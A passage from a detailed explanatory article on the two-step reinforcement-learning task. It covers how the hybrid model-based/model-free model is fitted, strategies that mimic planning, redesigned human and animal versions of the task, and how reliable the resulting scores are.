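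The estimate of w also depends on the transition probabilities the researcher builds into the model. As the previous section explained, a different assumption can fit the choices equally well, but it changes both w and β. A learner with a w of 0.39 and a β of 5 under the 70/30 assumption would have a w of about 0.30 and a β of about 4.35 under the 80/20 assumption. Comparing w between people is therefore more meaningful than interpreting its absolute size, provided the researcher uses the same model for everyone.

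### Fitting the model to a person

The hybrid model has seven free parameters: λ, p, w, two learning rates and two values of β. Daw and colleagues estimated them separately for each person by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the person's choices most probable.

The computer starts with one setting of the parameters and goes through the session in order. For each choice, it calculates the probability that the model would choose what the participant chose. It then updates the model's values using the participant's actual choice, transition and reward, so the values always reflect what the participant experienced. At the end, it adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is negative, so researchers usually reverse the sign and report the negative log-likelihood, where a smaller number means a better fit. The computer repeats the process with other settings until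 it can't improve the fit.

Suppose a participant completed ten trials identical to the worked one, repeating A after six and switching after four. The negative log-likelihood would be 7.52 for the model-free learner, 7.74 for the model-based learner and 6.76 for the hybrid with w at 0.39. The four switches raise the model-free learner's score sharply because it gave each a probability of only 0.22, while the six repeats raise the model-based learner's score. In a real session the values differ from trial to trial, but the score builds up in the same way.

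The search can settle on parameters that are better than any nearby setting but not the best overall. To reduce that risk, Kool and colleagues started the search from 25 random points for each participant. They also used weak prior assumptions about some parameters to discourage extreme estimates. To test the method, they simulated 200 learners with known parameters on their revised version of the task and estimated those parameters from the simulated choices. The correlation between the true and estimated w was 0.68, so the estimates were informative but had considerable error.

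### What the hybrid model showed

Across the 17 participants in the 2011 experiment, the median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.29 to 0.59. The median differed significantly from both 0 and 1. To make that test meaningful, Daw and colleagues let the estimates go below 0 and above 1. If they had confined the estimates to that range, random error could only have pushed a pure learner's estimate towards the middle, and even a group of pure learners would have looked mixed.

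The median λ was 0.57, again significantly different from 0 and 1. People's model-free learning about their first choice therefore seems to have used both the final reward and the value of the second-stage option they reached.

The model predicted choices better than chance for all 17 people, but far from perfectly. The median negative log-likelihood was about 201. Guessing at 50% would give about 276 for a person who completed 199 trials, which involve 398 choices. The median score corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for the choice the person made. The remaining error is probably due in part to random choice, and some may come from strategies that the model leaves out.

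A fitted w can fall between 0 and 1 even when the model doesn't need both parts, because a model with more parameters can always fit at least as closely as a simpler version of itself, even if the extra parameters only capture noise. Daw and colleagues therefore compared the hybrid with four simpler versions in two ways. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than the extra parameters would produce by chance. A Bayesian comparison averages each model's fit over the plausible values of its parameters, so values that fit badly lower a flexible model's score.

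| Model | Negative log-likelihood, all 17 people | People favouring the hybrid, likelihood-ratio test | People favouring the hybrid, Bayesian comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 3,364 | – | – |
| Model-free only | 3,418 | 5 | 11 |
| Model-based only | 3,501 | 14 | 15 |
| Hybrid with λ = 0 | 3,452 | 14 | 16 |
| Hybrid with λ = 1 | 3,392 | 4 | 8 |

For the group as a whole, the hybrid was better than every simpler version by both methods. Individually, most people's choices clearly ruled out a pure planner, but the likelihood-ratio test ruled out a pure model-free learner for only 5 of the 17. This is weaker evidence of planning in individuals than the regression gave, partly because the test uses each person's data alone.

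Daw and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that different people used different models. They put the probability that the hybrid was the most common of the five models at 92%, but they estimated that 48% of people used it. The model-free learner came next at 18%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that both influences were present in the group, but much weaker evidence that every participant combined them.

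A larger experiment found the same pattern of choices but left some doubt about the model. Kool and colleagues gave the original design to people recruited online and analysed data from 197 of them, with 125 trials each. Reward and the reward-by-transition interaction both had significant effects, and the median w was 0.27. The hybrid model scored better on the Akaike information criterion, but the pure model-free learner scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily in a data set of this size. Kool and colleagues kept the hybrid because earlier studies supported it and because they needed an estimate of w for each person. These are reasonable grounds for using the model, but they are not new evidence that it is correct.

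### One trial back or the whole session

The stay-probability analysis uses only the previous trial, but a learner's values build up over many trials. With a learning rate of 0.5 and λ at 1, the latest reward or loss makes up half of a model-free value, and the analysis leaves out the other half, which comes from everything before it.

This can make a planner's choice look like evidence against planning. Suppose that option E in blue has often been rewarded recently and a planner values it at 0.8, while the other second-stage options are worth 0.5. The planner tries A, makes a common transition to pink and is rewarded for choosing C, whose value rises to 0.75. The best option in blue is still worth slightly more, so the chance of repeating A is 0.48. If the planner switches to B, the stay analysis records a switch after a rewarded common transition, which lowers the interaction. Differences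 in history matter less if they are spread evenly over the four kinds of trial, but in some versions of the task they are not.

The hybrid model handles this case correctly because it carries the value of E forward from earlier trials. *Reliance on model-based and model-free control in obesity* cites the model's use of the whole experiment as the reason for fitting it.

A regression that uses several past trials falls between the two methods. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* describes a version with separate predictors for each kind of trial at each distance into the past. It can show whether a reward after a rare transition still affects the first-stage choice two trials later. The researcher does not have to specify how the participant learns, but each additional past trial in the regression adds more coefficients.

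The hybrid model needs only seven parameters because it makes much stronger assumptions. It assumes an exact form for the updates, a memory for repetition that extends back only one trial, and a w that stays the same throughout the session. If someone plans carefully for the first hundred trials and then stops, the fit will give an intermediate w that describes neither period. The regression has the same problem, since its coefficients also average over the session. But it needs no learning rates or starting values, and Daw and colleagues ran it first because it depended less on theory. Interpreting the interaction as planning does depend on theory, because that interpretation is based on how the two simulated learners behave.

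Neither method uses the time people take to choose. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a study of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, compares second-stage response times as well as stay probabilities. Someone who expects the common transition may take longer to choose after a rare one. Such a delay is further evidence that a person knows the transitions, but it doesn't show that they use them to plan.

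Model comparison is also limited to the models the researcher includes. Daw and colleagues compared a model-free learner, a model-based learner and mixtures of the two. The fitting procedure produces a w for any sequence of choices, even one made by a person or machine using some other strategy.

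## When the signature misleads

Researchers have built simulated learners that show a reward-by-transition interaction without planning, or an effect of reward without using stored values, so neither result proves how a learner made its choices. In some cases the statistics produce the misleading result, and a better analysis removes it. In others the learner uses a strategy that neither of Daw and colleagues' two learners uses, or plans with a mistaken idea of the task.

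### Values carried into the trial

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated a simplified design they call the reduced task. They wanted a version suitable for animals, which have little reason to plan in the original task because planning earns hardly any extra reward. In the reduced task, common transitions have a probability of 0.8 and each second-stage state offers only one option. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these reward probabilities swap every 50 trials.

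The simulated model-free learner, with λ equal to 1, did not use information about transitions. Over ten sessions of 10,000 trials, it still showed a strong reward-by-transition interaction.

The explanation lies in what the learner had already learned before each trial began. Suppose that pink is currently the better state, which makes A the better first choice. The learner's choice then affects how often each kind of trial occurs:

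| Kind of trial | After choosing A | After choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after a common transition | 64% | 16% |
| Reward after a rare transition | 4% | 16% |
| No reward after a common transition | 16% | 64% |
| No reward after a rare transition | 16% | 4% |

Sorting trials by reward and transition therefore also partly sorts them by whether the learner chose the better option. A learner that chose the better option usually valued it more highly already, so it is more likely to choose that option again.

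Some numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the learner's values have settled at the true chances of reward, 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B, with a learning rate of 0.5 and β at 5. It picks A about 86% of the time. After a win with A it repeats A with a probability of 0.93, and after a win with B it repeats B with a probability of 0.48. The transition makes no difference to either figure. But about 96% of rewarded common trials began with A, compared with about 60% of rewarded rare trials, so the averages differ:

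| Previous trial | Common transition | Rare transition |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reward | 0.34 | 0.51 |

These stay probabilities look like those of a learner that combines both strategies, although this one cannot plan at all.

The original task produces the same error, but so weakly that Akam, Costa and Dayan saw no reason to doubt the earlier human studies. Its transitions and rewards are more random, so a single trial is weaker evidence of whether the learner chose well. Feher da Silva and Hare found that the error depends on one state staying more rewarding than the other long enough for the learner to develop a preference. In one published design, the two reward probabilities had only a 2% chance of swapping on each trial. When Feher da Silva and Hare raised that chance to 20% in a session of 250 trials, the usual model-free pattern returned.

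To correct the error, a researcher can add a predictor to the regression for whether the previous choice was the better one:

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b₀ + b₁ · R + b₂ · T + b₃ · R · T + b₄ · C]))

C is +1 if the previous first-stage choice commonly leads to the better-paying state and −1 otherwise. The other terms are unchanged. In the example, the transition adds nothing to the prediction once the researcher knows that the learner chose A and won. The new coefficient b₄ captures the tendency to repeat good choices, which b₃ would otherwise absorb.

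In the simulations, this correction removed the model-free learner's false interaction. It also shrank the planner's interaction by about a third, because starting values had contributed to that too. The correction worked less well when reward probabilities drifted, because C had only two values and could not reflect how much better one state was than the other. Setting C to the difference between the two reward probabilities solved this problem.

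With this correction, the regression may need more data to separate C from the interaction term, because the two are correlated. The experimenter must also know the true reward probabilities, which participants never see. For designs in which one state always yields more reward, Feher da Silva and Hare use two other predictors: the participant's first-stage choice and the second-stage state they reached.

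### The last reward as a cue

A better regression can't help when a learner has found a different way to solve the task. Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated a learner that treats the end of one trial as a signal for the next choice. The four possible signals are a win in pink, a loss in pink, a win in blue and a loss in blue. The learner stores separate values for A and B after each signal and updates them by ordinary model-free learning.

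With enough practice, it settles on this rule:

| End of the previous trial | Next first-stage choice |
|---|---|
| Win in pink | A |
| Loss in pink | B |
| Win in blue | B |
| Loss in blue | A |

Suppose the learner picks A, makes a rare transition to blue and wins. Under the rule, it picks B next, as a planner would tend to do. If it had lost in blue, it would have picked A again. A learner that always followed the rule would stay after every rewarded common and every unrewarded rare trial, and switch after all the others. Its choices would show the strongest possible reward-by-transition interaction, but it would be using a fixed habit for each of four situations, without ever working out where A or B will lead.

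The rule works because a win in pink suggests that pink is the better state, and A commonly leads there. In the reduced task, the better state brings a win on 80% of visits and the worse state brings a loss on 80%. The rule therefore gives the better first choice on 80% of trials, wherever the previous trial ended. It earns a reward on about 61% of trials, slightly more than the 59% the ordinary model-free learner earned in the simulations. The rule also needs no relearning when the states swap.

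A regression that includes several past trials can expose this strategy. The cue-following learner uses only the latest trial, while a planner's choices also depend on older trials, whose influence gradually fades. The interaction is also much weaker in the original task, because a win in pink in that task is poor evidence that A is the better choice.

### Inferring a hidden condition

A learner can do better by combining evidence from many trials. In latent-state inference, it assumes that the task is always in one of a few hidden conditions, estimates which one is likely, and follows a fixed rule for each. The reduced task has two such conditions, one in which pink is the better state and one in which blue is.

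Let q be the learner's belief, from 0 to 1, that pink is better. After a win in pink or a loss in blue, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new q = 0.8 · q / [0.8 · q + 0.2 · (1 − q)]

After a loss in pink or a win in blue, the 0.8 and 0.2 change places. The learner then allows for the chance, ω, that the states have swapped since the last trial:

q for the next trial = (1 − ω) · q + ω · (1 − q)

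It mostly picks A when q is above 0.5 and mostly picks B when q is below 0.5.

Suppose q starts at 0.5 and ω is 0.02, or one swap in 50 trials. A win in pink raises q to about 0.79, and a second raises it to about 0.92. The learner then picks A, makes a rare transition to blue and wins. This lowers q to about 0.73, so the learner still favours A, whereas the cue-following learner would have switched at once. Another win in blue would lower q to about 0.41, and the learner would then favour B.

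This learner's choices look much like a planner's. They show the interaction, and the influence of past trials fades smoothly, so the regression with several past trials doesn't distinguish the two. With the best settings, the learner also earned about as much as the planner in the simulations.

Whether the latent-state learner counts as model-based depends on the definition. Akam, Costa and Dayan reserve the term for learners that predict the next state from the action they are considering. The latent-state learner doesn't do this when it chooses, but they accept that its representation of the hidden conditions is a kind of world model.

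Fitting both models to the simulated choices could still tell the two learners apart. Each learner's own model fitted its data best, but the differences in fit were small, especially in the original task, and each simulated data set had 100,000 trials. A person who completes 200 trials provides far less evidence, and their choices may not match either model exactly.

For most human studies, Akam, Costa and Dayan think the planner is the more likely explanation. Participants learn about the transitions from the instructions, and a session of about 200 trials gives them little time to discover a shortcut. The shortcut is more plausible in animals, which practise for much longer, and [the same doubt applies to trained networks]. A shortcut might also explain why, after extensive practice, a demanding second task no longer disrupts people's apparently model-based choices.

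A more direct remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally. If A starts to lead mostly to blue, believing that pink is better is no longer a reason to pick A. A planner only has to update its transition probabilities, but a latent-state learner needs a separate rule for each combination of rewards and transitions. But people find tasks with these reversals hard. Researchers in Lisbon gave one to 42 healthy volunteers and then stopped using it because it was too complex for most of them.

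### Stored predictions of where actions lead

A learner can also save itself the work of planning by storing long-run predictions about the states it will visit. This is the successor representation. For each state s, the learner stores M(s, s′), the number of times it expects to visit each state s′ afterwards, with later visits sometimes counting for less. It separately stores R(s′), the reward it expects in each state, and combines them when it needs a value:

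V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

The learner can build M through prediction errors, much as a model-free learner builds values. It doesn't need to search through the steps between s and s′ when choosing, because M already summarises them. If a reward changes, the learner updates one entry in R, and every value that depends on that entry changes too.

In the two-step task, a learner of this kind could store a prediction for each first-stage option: 0.7 visits to pink and 0.3 to blue after A, and the reverse after B. Multiplying these predictions by the current best values in pink and blue and adding the results gives exactly the same values as planning. No analysis of first-stage choices could tell the two methods apart while the transitions stay fixed.

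The methods differ when a link in the middle of a path changes. Researchers tested this with a simpler task in which people watched two chains of three pictures. One chain ended in a larger reward than the other. After learning both chains, participants rated which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the middle and final pictures, with one of two changes:

- **Reward revaluation.** The two final pictures swapped rewards.
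- **Transition revaluation.** The two middle pictures swapped the final pictures that they led to.

Finally, participants rated the starting pictures again. Swapping either the rewards or the links makes the other starting picture the better one, so a planner should reverse its preference after either change. A model-free learner should not, because it has not returned to the start. A learner with a successor representation should adjust only when the rewards swap, because after a link swap its stored prediction for each starting picture is still the old final picture.

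The analysis covered 58 people, who each played 20 short games. They changed their preferences after both reward and transition revaluation, but more after reward revaluation. They also took longer to respond after transition revaluation. Neither full planning nor the successor representation explains all of these results, and the researchers proposed that people combine the two.

One objection is that people may find new links harder to learn than new rewards. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which participants chose their own routes through the rooms of a castle. In one added condition, a large new reward appeared at the end of a route that the participant had previously had no reason to take. Only a reward had changed, but this changed the best route from the middle room, so the old predictions at the start were now wrong. People adjusted less well here than after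 an ordinary reward revaluation, and about as well as after a change in the links, so difficulty in learning links doesn't explain the result.

The experiments leave open how the combination works. People might plan at the moment of choice when they notice that their predictions are out of date, or they might update those predictions beforehand by mentally replaying what they have seen. The experiments show that people use stored predictions of this kind in some decisions, which makes such predictions a serious alternative to planning in the two-step task. But because the tasks differ from the two-step task, the experiments don't show how much of the usual interaction comes from stored predictions.

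### Sequences of actions

The effect of reward can also mislead. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed that people plan but sometimes choose a whole sequence of actions at once, as when someone decides to tie a shoelace and then carries out the steps without considering each one. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) explains how this could look like model-free learning.

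Suppose the participant decides at the start of a trial to pick A and then press the left key, whichever state appears. She makes a rare transition to blue, presses left and wins a coin. If she didn't attend to the state, she knows only that "A, then left" led to a coin, because the coin looks the same in either state. She now expects more from that sequence and is more likely to repeat it, starting with A. The analysis counts a stay after a rewarded rare transition as evidence of model-free learning, even though she chose the sequence for its expected result.

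Dezfouli and Balleine found signs of such sequences in people's second-stage choices. After a reward, people who repeated their first action were also more likely to repeat their second, even when they had reached a different second-stage state with different options. They also pressed the key faster when they repeated both actions. The explanation fits best when each option keeps the same position on the screen. In Daw and colleagues' original experiment, the computer shuffled the positions, so a fixed sequence of keys would not have selected the same options from one trial to the next.

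To separate sequences from model-free learning, Morris and Cushman replaced the coin with a payoff between −5 and 5 points and gave each second-stage option its own final screen. A planner that chose a sequence could now see which path had led to the points. The effect of reward disappeared in simulations of 1,000 such planners but remained in the choices of 96 people recruited online, where the regression coefficients were 0.16 for reward and 0.29 for the interaction. The same people also showed the signs of action sequences, so the two explanations are compatible.

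People might still have ignored the final screen and credited the points to the whole sequence, so Morris and Cushman ran another experiment, with 197 people in the analysis. Every rare transition now led to a red state, which was equally likely after either first-stage choice. Both options in the red state gave the same payoff. A good result there gave no information about whether A or B was better, so a planner should have ignored it when choosing between them. But people were more likely to repeat their first choice after a good result in the red state.

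Signs that people were using action sequences, by contrast, appeared after common transitions but not after visits to the red state. So people seem to have chosen sequences by planning, while model-free learning affected their single actions. This is good evidence that model-free learning influences choices in such tasks, although it doesn't show how much of the reward effect in earlier studies came from sequences.

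### Planning with a different or mistaken model

Even a planner that understands the task perfectly does not always produce the textbook pattern. Feher da Silva and Hare show that its choices also depend on how often the second-stage options give a reward. Suppose the best option in each state has a value of 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.5. A win raises that value by 0.1, while a loss lowers it by 0.4, because the loss is more surprising.

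Losses therefore have more influence on the next choice. A loss after a common transition makes the planner much more likely to switch, and a loss after a rare transition makes it much more likely to stay. When wins and losses are weighted equally, the planner stays less often after common transitions than after rare ones. This difference reverses when the two best values add up to less than 1, and disappears only when they add up to exactly 1. A researcher who assumes that a planner shows no separate effect of the transition could mistake the difference for a sign of another strategy.

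A planner's beliefs about the transitions can also alter its signature. Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated a planner that kept revising its transition probabilities, as a person might if they hadn't been told that the probabilities were fixed. When the planner gave great weight to the latest transition, the interaction between reward and transition shrank and their separate effects grew. Such a planner may repeat A after a rewarded rare transition, as a model-free learner would, because it now expects A to lead to blue.

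Feher da Silva and Hare came to suspect such misunderstandings by accident. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their account of the project, they had designed a two-stage task to study habits and found that rewards sometimes made participants less likely to repeat a choice. They could not explain this with either standard learner. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave the events physical causes.

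The conference poster *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) describes two versions of the story. Twenty-one people played a version about magic carpets and 24 played one about spaceships. Both versions gave a reason for the rare transitions and kept the original probabilities. With these stories, people on average behaved much more like pure planners. The researchers had expected the stories to reduce confusion, but not to make the evidence of model-free learning disappear.

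They also simulated planners with mistaken models. One kind of planner believed that a particular symbol was unlucky. Another learned at different rates after common and rare transitions, as a person might if she treated results after a rare transition as flukes. A small calculation shows why this matters. Take the planner from the earlier examples, with all best values at 0.5, a clear favourite in each state and β at 5. Let its learning rate be 0.5 after a common transition but only 0.1 after a rare one:

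| Previous trial | Change in the value of the state visited | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after a common transition | +0.25 | 0.62 |
| Reward after a rare transition | +0.05 | 0.48 |
| No reward after a common transition | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| No reward after a rare transition | −0.05 | 0.52 |

The interaction remains, but the learner now also stays more often after a reward (0.55 on average) than after no reward (0.45). In the regression, the coefficient for reward is 0.2 and the coefficient for the interaction is 0.3. A researcher would normally conclude that this learner combines planning with model-free learning, although it only plans. The hybrid model would have the same problem, because it has a single learning rate for every visit to the second stage.

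Hare and Feher da Silva argue from this that the model-free part of the usual mixture may be largely a measurement error. They also report that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways. Their conclusion became slightly more cautious before publication. Their 2019 preprint, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, describes choices with little or no "model-free influence", while the published abstract narrows this to "simple model-free influence", which leaves room for more complicated kinds of model-free learning.

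Other researchers have since adopted the new instructions. In *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a study of women with post-traumatic stress disorder, participants completed the magic-carpet tutorial, answered seven multiple-choice questions and played 25 practice trials. Such a quiz can catch some misunderstandings before they affect the results. But a task explained this clearly may no longer measure how people behave when they have to work out a situation for themselves.

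### The case for a real mixture

Researchers in Lisbon and New York studied the effect of instructions by giving people almost none. Their 204 participants were 109 healthy volunteers, 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 49 with other mood or anxiety disorders. They played a simplified version of the task, with only one option in each second-stage state. Each person completed four sessions of 300 trials in one day, at first without being told how the task worked.

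In the first session, reward strongly affected whether the 67 healthy volunteers who played the version with fixed transitions repeated their first-stage choice, but reward and transition type did not interact significantly. After three sessions, a model that included planning fitted significantly better than a purely model-free one for only 10 of the 67. But people had learned something about the transitions. Even in the first session, they took about 399 milliseconds to press the second-stage key after a common transition and 514 milliseconds after a rare one. They were apparently preparing for the likely state without using that knowledge to make their first choice.

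Before the fourth session, the researchers explained the task to some of the participants. Among healthy volunteers who had not been planning, 21 of the 41 who received the explanation began to show significant evidence of planning, compared with only 1 of the 16 who received none. The explanation also helped people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Of the 41 who had not been planning, 15 began to plan, although earlier studies of the original task had found less planning in this group.

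These results support Hare and Feher da Silva's claim that instructions have a large effect, but the researchers disagreed with them about what causes model-free choices. The simulated planners with mistaken models still showed a strong interaction, whereas people in the first session showed almost none. Reward also affected people's choices from the start, before they had much time to form a detailed but mistaken model. Simple reinforcement seems to explain these early choices better. The researchers acknowledged that this is only indirect evidence about the original task, where participants do receive instructions.

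Morris and Cushman also gave their participants a full explanation, with a story about spaceships and instructions that described the transition structure, yet reward still affected the participants' choices. In the experiment with the red state, the analysis included only people who said afterwards that they had believed that both first choices were equally likely to lead to that state and that both options there paid the same. A misunderstanding of those facts therefore can't easily explain why a payoff in the red state affected their next choice.

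The same experiment also shows how common misunderstandings are. Morris and Cushman excluded 84 of the 281 remaining participants, about 30%, because these people said they had not believed one or both of these facts, even though the instructions had stated them clearly. A defender of the planning account could add that a spaceship story may still leave gaps if it doesn't explain every part of the task. This would explain why the two spaceship studies had different results, but nobody has shown that it does.

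Studies of animals offer some further support for a mixture. Two monkeys that each completed about 15,000 trials of a similar task continued to be influenced by both reward history and transitions. Confusing verbal instructions cannot explain this, since monkeys receive none. But so much practice gives an animal time to learn the shortcuts that Akam, Costa and Dayan describe, so the influence of transitions may not come from planning.

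Together, the experiments provide strong evidence that model-free learning affects some human choices. They give much less support for using a fitted w to measure the strength of that influence. In the original task, the same value could come from a person who partly relies on habit or from one who plans with a mistaken model.

Researchers who accept that people mix the two strategies also question how the hybrid model combines them. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, analysed choices and response times from 553 participants across four data sets. They expected planning to have more influence when the two systems favoured different options and disagreed strongly about their values, but it had less influence when the disagreement about values was larger, and people also chose more cautiously. Strong disagreement tended to occur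 when each system also assigned the options very different values, so Lei and Solway could not be sure whether the disagreement or those differences were responsible. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, find that the demands of the environment also affect which strategy people use.

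## Later versions of the task and how well the score holds up in people

Planning takes effort, and in the original two-step task it adds almost nothing to earnings. Kool and colleagues simulated the hybrid learner with 11 values of w from 0 to 1, across a wide range of learning rates and values of β, on 1,000 sets of drifting reward probabilities. Earnings hardly changed as w rose, whatever the learning rate and β. This makes a low w hard to interpret. A person who scores low may be poor at planning, or she may not bother to plan because she sees no sign that she would earn more by doing so.

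### Why planning earned so little

A rough calculation suggests that choosing well at the first stage earns participants little extra money. If the four reward probabilities are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the best option in one second-stage state beats the best option in the other by about 0.13 on average. With 70% transitions, choosing the right first-stage option instead of the wrong one raises the chance of reward by 0.4 · 0.13, or about 0.05. Over 201 trials, a participant who always made the right first choice would win about five more coins than one who chose at random, even if both chose perfectly at the second stage. At 20 pence a coin, that is about £1. The actual advantage of planning over model-free learning is smaller, because real planners don't always know which first choice is right and model-free learners get part of the gain too.

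Kool and colleagues traced the problem to five features of the design. The first is the narrow range of reward probabilities. Widening it to 0 to 1 doubles the average difference between two options, to about one-third. The second is that the probabilities drift slowly, which gives a model-free learner time to keep up. With the wider range, planning had its largest advantage when the standard deviation of each step was 0.2, eight times the original figure. With much faster drift, anything either method learned was soon out of date.

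Rare transitions also undo good first choices, because they send the planner to the wrong state on 30% of trials. The second-stage choice makes the first choice less important, since a state with two options probably has at least one decent one. Finally, getting a coin or nothing on a single trial is weak evidence of an option's true chance of reward. If an option gives points equal to its current value, one visit is enough to learn that value.

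Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations of these changes and found that versions with a single change were barely better than the original. With all five changes, the average effect of w on earnings was about 230 times as large. That multiple overstates the improvement because the original effect was so close to zero, but the effect was also much larger than in any version with four changes.

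### A version in which planning pays

In the redesigned task, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other always to the purple planet. Each planet has one alien, which gives between −4 and +5 points, and these amounts drift quickly.

Without rare transitions, the researcher can tell the learners apart by checking whether a reward earned with one pair of ships affects choices between the other pair. In one example, the first pair is W and X, the second pair is Y and Z, and W and Y fly to the red planet. A participant picks W and earns 5 points. If the next trial offers Y and Z, a planner picks Y because it also leads to the red planet. A model-free learner has raised its value for W only, so the 5 points do not affect its choice between Y and Z. If the next trial offers W and X again, both learners favour W.

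Kool and colleagues gave this version to one group of people online and the original to another, with 125 trials each:

| | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 197 | 184 |
| Median w | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between w and earnings | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Predicted earnings per trial when w is 0 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted earnings per trial when w is 1 | about 0.52 | 1.25 |

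In the redesigned task, a pure planner would earn about twice as much as a pure model-free learner. People also relied more on planning, as expected if they weigh its benefits against its effort. But the two groups' tasks differed in many ways, and Kool and colleagues acknowledge that reliable transitions or the threat of losing points might prompt people to plan without weighing benefits against effort.

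One drawback of the redesign is that stay probabilities no longer separate the learners clearly. If the red planet has been giving good rewards for a while, a model-free learner will have learned that both W and Y are good, so it too tends to return to red when the pair changes. Researchers therefore have to rely on a fitted w. The model used to fit w also didn't fully match people's behavior. When the pair changed after a reward, people returned to the same planet less often than even the simulated model-free learner did. Kool and colleagues suspect that people forgot some of what they had learned, since they had four ships and two planets to keep track of.

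The new version may also measure an even simpler kind of planning than the original required. A participant who thinks of W and Y as "the red ships" can use that knowledge of the task's structure to transfer a reward from one to the other without imagining a journey.

Held and colleagues used nearly the same task to test whether people learn when planning is worthwhile. They changed only how often the starting pair switched. Their 140 students first played 125 trials in which the pair either switched 80% of the time or repeated 80% of the time. If the pair rarely switches, repeating the last good choice works well enough. In simulations, w correlated weakly with earnings when the pair switched often (0.17) and almost not at all when it usually repeated (0.04).

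All the students then played another 125 trials in which the pair switched half the time. The researchers fitted the model to only these trials, so that both groups' scores came from the same conditions. Students who had experienced frequent switches had a mean w of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the others, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Nobody had told the students about the switching, and they received no money for their points.

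This is better evidence that experience can shift the balance, because the task was otherwise the same. But the evidence depends on the fitted model. A regression on the students' choices to stay or switch showed no reliable difference between the groups. Held and colleagues also note that frequent switching may have prevented habits from forming. In that case, w could have risen without the students learning anything about the value of planning.

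### Versions for animals

Animals cannot read instructions, so researchers need a version that is easy to learn and rewards planning enough for an animal to plan. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody introduced one for rats in 2017. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes a task of this kind, in which a rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports and a sound then signals whether the left or the right outcome port is open. The rat must go to the open port, where it may receive water.

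Thomas Akam and his co-workers built a similar task for mice, described in Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. The main differences from the original are:

| | Original, for people | Rats | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition | 70%, fixed | 80%, fixed | 80%, with reversals |
| Options in each second-stage state | 2 | 1 | 1 |
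| Chance of reward | Drifts between 25% and 75% | 80% in one state and 20% in the other, swapping at times | 80% and 20%, or 40% in both, in blocks |

Having one option in each second-stage state makes the first choice matter more and gives the animal less to remember. Another rat version kept four second-stage outcomes but placed them at only two locations. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* acknowledges that some rats may have confused outcomes at the same location. With a single option, however, researchers lose the second-stage choices, which in the original task show directly how the participant values the options.

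Blocks of steady reward make the better state much easier to identify. They also make the task more predictable, so a well-trained animal can use the cue-following and hidden-condition shortcuts described in the previous section. Planning more may also bring a person or animal little extra reward. When Kool and colleagues simulated the version by Akam, Costa and Dayan on which the mouse task builds, a higher w raised earnings mainly for learners with a low learning rate and a high β.

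Animals also need a lot of practice, which may change the strategy under study. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, a review of tasks shared between species, reports that rats on a two-step task showed little sign of model-free learning, and that the researchers suspected the rats' long training was the cause. The review suggests adjusting the amount of training until rats and people rely on model-free learning to the same extent. That would make the scores match, but the rats might still be using a different process to reach theirs.

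To guard against the shortcuts, the mouse task reverses the transitions from time to time, as described in the previous section. Seventeen mice learned the task in about three weeks and then completed about 230,000 trials. By the end of blocks in which one port was better, they chose that port 68% of the time. They also adjusted somewhat faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did, which suggests that they were tracking the transitions.

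But the reward-by-transition interaction, the usual sign of planning, was close to zero in the mice. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward, and also after a common transition. This fits the earlier finding that the interaction shrinks when a planner keeps revising its transition probabilities, because a common transition then becomes a reason to repeat the choice. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, such a planner showed strong effects of reward and of transition and a smaller interaction, while a model-free learner showed little besides an effect of reward.

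The model that best fitted the mice's choices combined model-based and model-free strategies with forgetting, a tendency to repeat choices from several trials back, and habits tied to particular movements. Researchers can fit such a model to hundreds of thousands of trials, but not to the 200 that a person usually completes. They also cannot easily use reversals to prevent shortcuts in people, since the volunteers in Lisbon found a task with reversals too complex.

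### Reliability in people

A score that describes a person should come out about the same when a researcher measures that person twice. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*. In their study, 554 young people, aged 14 to 24 at the start, played the task twice, about a year and a half apart on average.

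The researchers first measured how consistent the scores were within a session. They scored the odd and even trials separately and calculated the correlation, r, between the two sets of scores across people. Each half contains only half the trials, so they used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the whole session:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A value of 0.7 is the usual minimum. They then measured stability over time by correlating the scores from the two sessions:

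| Score | Within a session | Between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction, calculated for each person alone | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Interaction, from a hierarchical regression | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Response-time difference, calculated for each person alone | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| w, fitted to each person's choices alone | – | 0.16 |
| w, fitted hierarchically to choices | – | 0.21 |

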